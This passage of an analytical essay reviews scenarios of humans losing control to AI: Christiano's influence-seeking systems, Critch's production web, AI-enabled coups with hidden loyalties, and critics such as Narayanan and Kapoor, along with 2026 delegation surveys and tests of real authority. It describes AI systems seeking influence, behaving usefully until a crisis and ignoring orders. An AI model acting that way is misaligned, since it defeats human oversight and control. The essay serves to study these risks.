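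At first people would notice when a measure was failing and choose a better one. As the system grew more complicated, they would need AI to choose the measures too, and would have to judge its success by some other easy measure. China's exaggerated harvest figures had a similar effect without AI, since officials reported what their superiors rewarded. In Christiano's version people do get richer for a while, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

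The second half of Christiano's story depends on the stronger assumption that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often this would happen. Such systems would do well in training because that is how they would gain influence. They would behave usefully until a war or cyberattack created a crisis in which people could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. There might also be no visible disaster, and a general might find one day that the automated army ignored an order. Christiano adds that people who deal well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

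*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) attributes the danger to competition between AI systems rather than to individual systems. In its main story, companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that do not use it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a self-sufficient "production web". People enjoy very cheap goods, so they struggle to prove in court that they have been harmed. By the time they realise that the web is using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to shut it down.

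Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the new firms, whereas in the original story the firms abandoned banks for digital currencies. The ending is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's. Fixing or closing one AI company might likewise achieve little.

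Shareholders presumably want to survive, so it is not obvious why they would let their firms' AIs ruin the environment if those AIs served them faithfully. The reason may be the same as with ordinary pollution, where each owner gets the profit from one firm but bears only a small part of the damage. In Critch's story, countries with strict rules also lose business to countries with loose ones. But governments have sometimes overcome this problem, as in the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and faithful AIs could help owners negotiate such agreements. The production web therefore requires either AIs that do not quite serve their owners or owners who repeatedly fail to agree. Repeated failure to agree seems quite possible, but it is a political failure that people might be able to correct.

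### A small group with an obedient workforce

People could also use AI to seize power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, the need for many people to cooperate. The attempted coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991, for instance, collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the parliament building in Moscow. If machines had been doing the soldiers' work, the plotters would have needed only control of the machines.

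Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to that person and not to the law. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. To prevent such coups, the researchers propose that AI systems refuse to help with them, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several parties share access to the most powerful systems.

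A coup of this kind would leave people in charge, so it would not be a takeover by AI. But it reverses premise 1 in the same way, because the plotters gain an institution's power by replacing its members with AI. It also requires fewer assumptions about AI, which only has to follow orders. For now, such a coup would be hard to carry out because armies and police forces consist mostly of people, and software cannot physically occupy a parliament.

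Guarding against this danger could increase the one in Christiano's story. To replace the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, an AI would have to refuse unlawful orders, but an AI that can refuse orders might also refuse lawful ones. Publishing clear rules in advance about which orders to refuse would help, but least in a coup, when both sides may claim to be the lawful government.

### Reasons to expect people to keep control

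The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will spread slowly enough for people to stay in charge. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates the invention of a method, the building of products that use it, and the spread of those products, each of which takes its own time. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the language model is an example of an invention, and the AI code editor is a product built on it. People then make simple apps with the editor, and only later change how they work to suit it. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign them. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

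They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that people became powerful by building tools, not through their brains alone, and that AI is another tool. This is close to premise 1. They conclude that people who use AI need not fall behind it, and that more and more jobs will consist of directing and checking AI systems. They expect control to remain "primarily" with people and organisations (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

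Slow adoption would help by giving institutions time to adapt. But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual, and decades of delay would not by themselves change its outcome. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it is an ordinary technology, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

People who supervise AI may not really control it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recounts an interview in which Narayanan described a foreseeable future where chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. The executives would still have the right to overrule the AI, but if they seldom knew enough to do so, Narayanan and Kapoor's future would be hard to distinguish from relative disempowerment.

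Another objection is that people will fight back. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the possibility that societies will notice and resist. Jedlička expects coalitions, political demands and open conflict, which could slow or reverse the process. Beliefs about AI could also have large effects before the technology does. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*.

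This is a gap in the scenarios, although Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and reply that countries that limit AI will lose wealth and influence to those that do not. Their reply is strongest where states compete fiercely, as they do over weapons, and weaker for schools or courts, where a country can choose its own approach without losing much. Jedlička's alternative is not entirely reassuring, because a society that reclaims its institutions through conflict may suffer badly.

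Evans and his colleagues suggest that we stop thinking of humans and AI as two rival sides. At the September working group on symbiogenesis, which Google partly funded, researchers considered the possibility that AI "in some sense becomes part of us", as Evans told the Santa Fe Institute. They plan a position paper and want to study "centaur" systems that combine human and machine intelligence. The biological comparison is less reassuring than they may intend. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, have been extremely successful in one sense, but they lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own. It is disputed whether people would be in the position of the host cell or the bacteria.

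Vicky Chuqiao Yang and Anders Sandberg make a more practical proposal in *Collective intelligence as infrastructure for reducing broad global catastrophic risks* (2022). They argue that the outcome of many catastrophes, from pandemics to nuclear war, depends on how well human groups such as governments and scientific communities process information spread among their members. Improving this would therefore help against many dangers at once. It would also address the weakness that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise, that people may not notice what is happening or agree on a response. But it would not remove the incentive to replace people, and a government that made better decisions with AI's help might come to rely on it more.

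### How much organisations delegated in 2026

Several surveys from 2026 asked how far organisations let AI act without approval. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government by the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics. Of these leaders, 41 per cent said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6 per cent said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own.

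Other figures show much more caution. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm in its survey, 90 per cent of the retailers and 85 per cent of the construction firms let agents look things up but not act on what they find. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited what agents could do alone.

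Part of the difference comes from the questions, since an agent that reorders stationery can "act on its own" without making a material decision. The executives who answer may know what their policy allows but not what happens every day, and consulting firms that sell help with AI controls have an interest in finding that controls are poor. These surveys also do not describe the whole economy. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that 20.2 per cent of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7 per cent in 2023. That is a fast rise given the expectation that AI will spread slowly.

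Surveys also show signs of the resistance that Jedlička expects. Plumb's (2026) *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* reports that, among companies already using autonomous agents, 75 per cent in July let agents make some changes to live software after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, compared with 56 per cent in August. The fall may not be a trend, because the two surveys may have reached different kinds of company. In EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 48 per cent of 1,667 executives said that agents acted across their workflows, and 75 per cent said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would count such delays as evidence that the checks on AI work. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competitors to look for ways around them.

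Delegation inside AI companies may matter more than these averages, because their agents help to build the next generation of AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that these companies disclose to what extent agents choose research questions, run experiments without approval and authorise major steps. The companies would also list the decisions they will never delegate, and explain how they prevent the people making those decisions from approving agents' proposals without scrutiny.

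### When delegation becomes loss of control

A person can sign off on a decision without having made it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A recruiter who chooses from a shortlist drawn up by AI has the formal authority to pick any applicant, but real authority only over the choice among those shortlisted.

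An institution can test whether its staff still exercise authority over an AI's decisions. Imagine a bank where a credit officer reviews 240 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and overturns only two. The system may be excellent, or the officer may have stopped checking. The bank could find out by inserting ten recommendations that it knows contain serious errors. An officer who catches nine of them is exercising real authority, while one who catches only one is mostly approving whatever the system decides.

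Even if the officer catches nothing, control is not necessarily lost for good, since the bank could retrain its staff or replace the system. *Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) examines how people have control as well as how they lose it. For an institution, having control plausibly includes being able to take the work back. That requires people who still know how to do it, a cost the institution can bear, and systems that stop when told to. A bank that has dismissed its credit officers and closed its training scheme may have lost control of lending even though its AI would obey an order to stop.

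The loss counts as a takeover only if people also want the decisions back. But if AI systems supply most of people's news, advice and company, they may influence whether people ever want this. Asking people whether they are satisfied is therefore a worse test than checking whether they can still take the decisions back.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, the money that AI spends without supervision, the complexity of new laws, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. The 2026 surveys come closest to measuring the first of these, but they mostly count permissions and don't measure how hard these would be to withdraw. An organisation could measure that by switching off its agents for a few days each year and recording which work stopped and how long people took to resume it.
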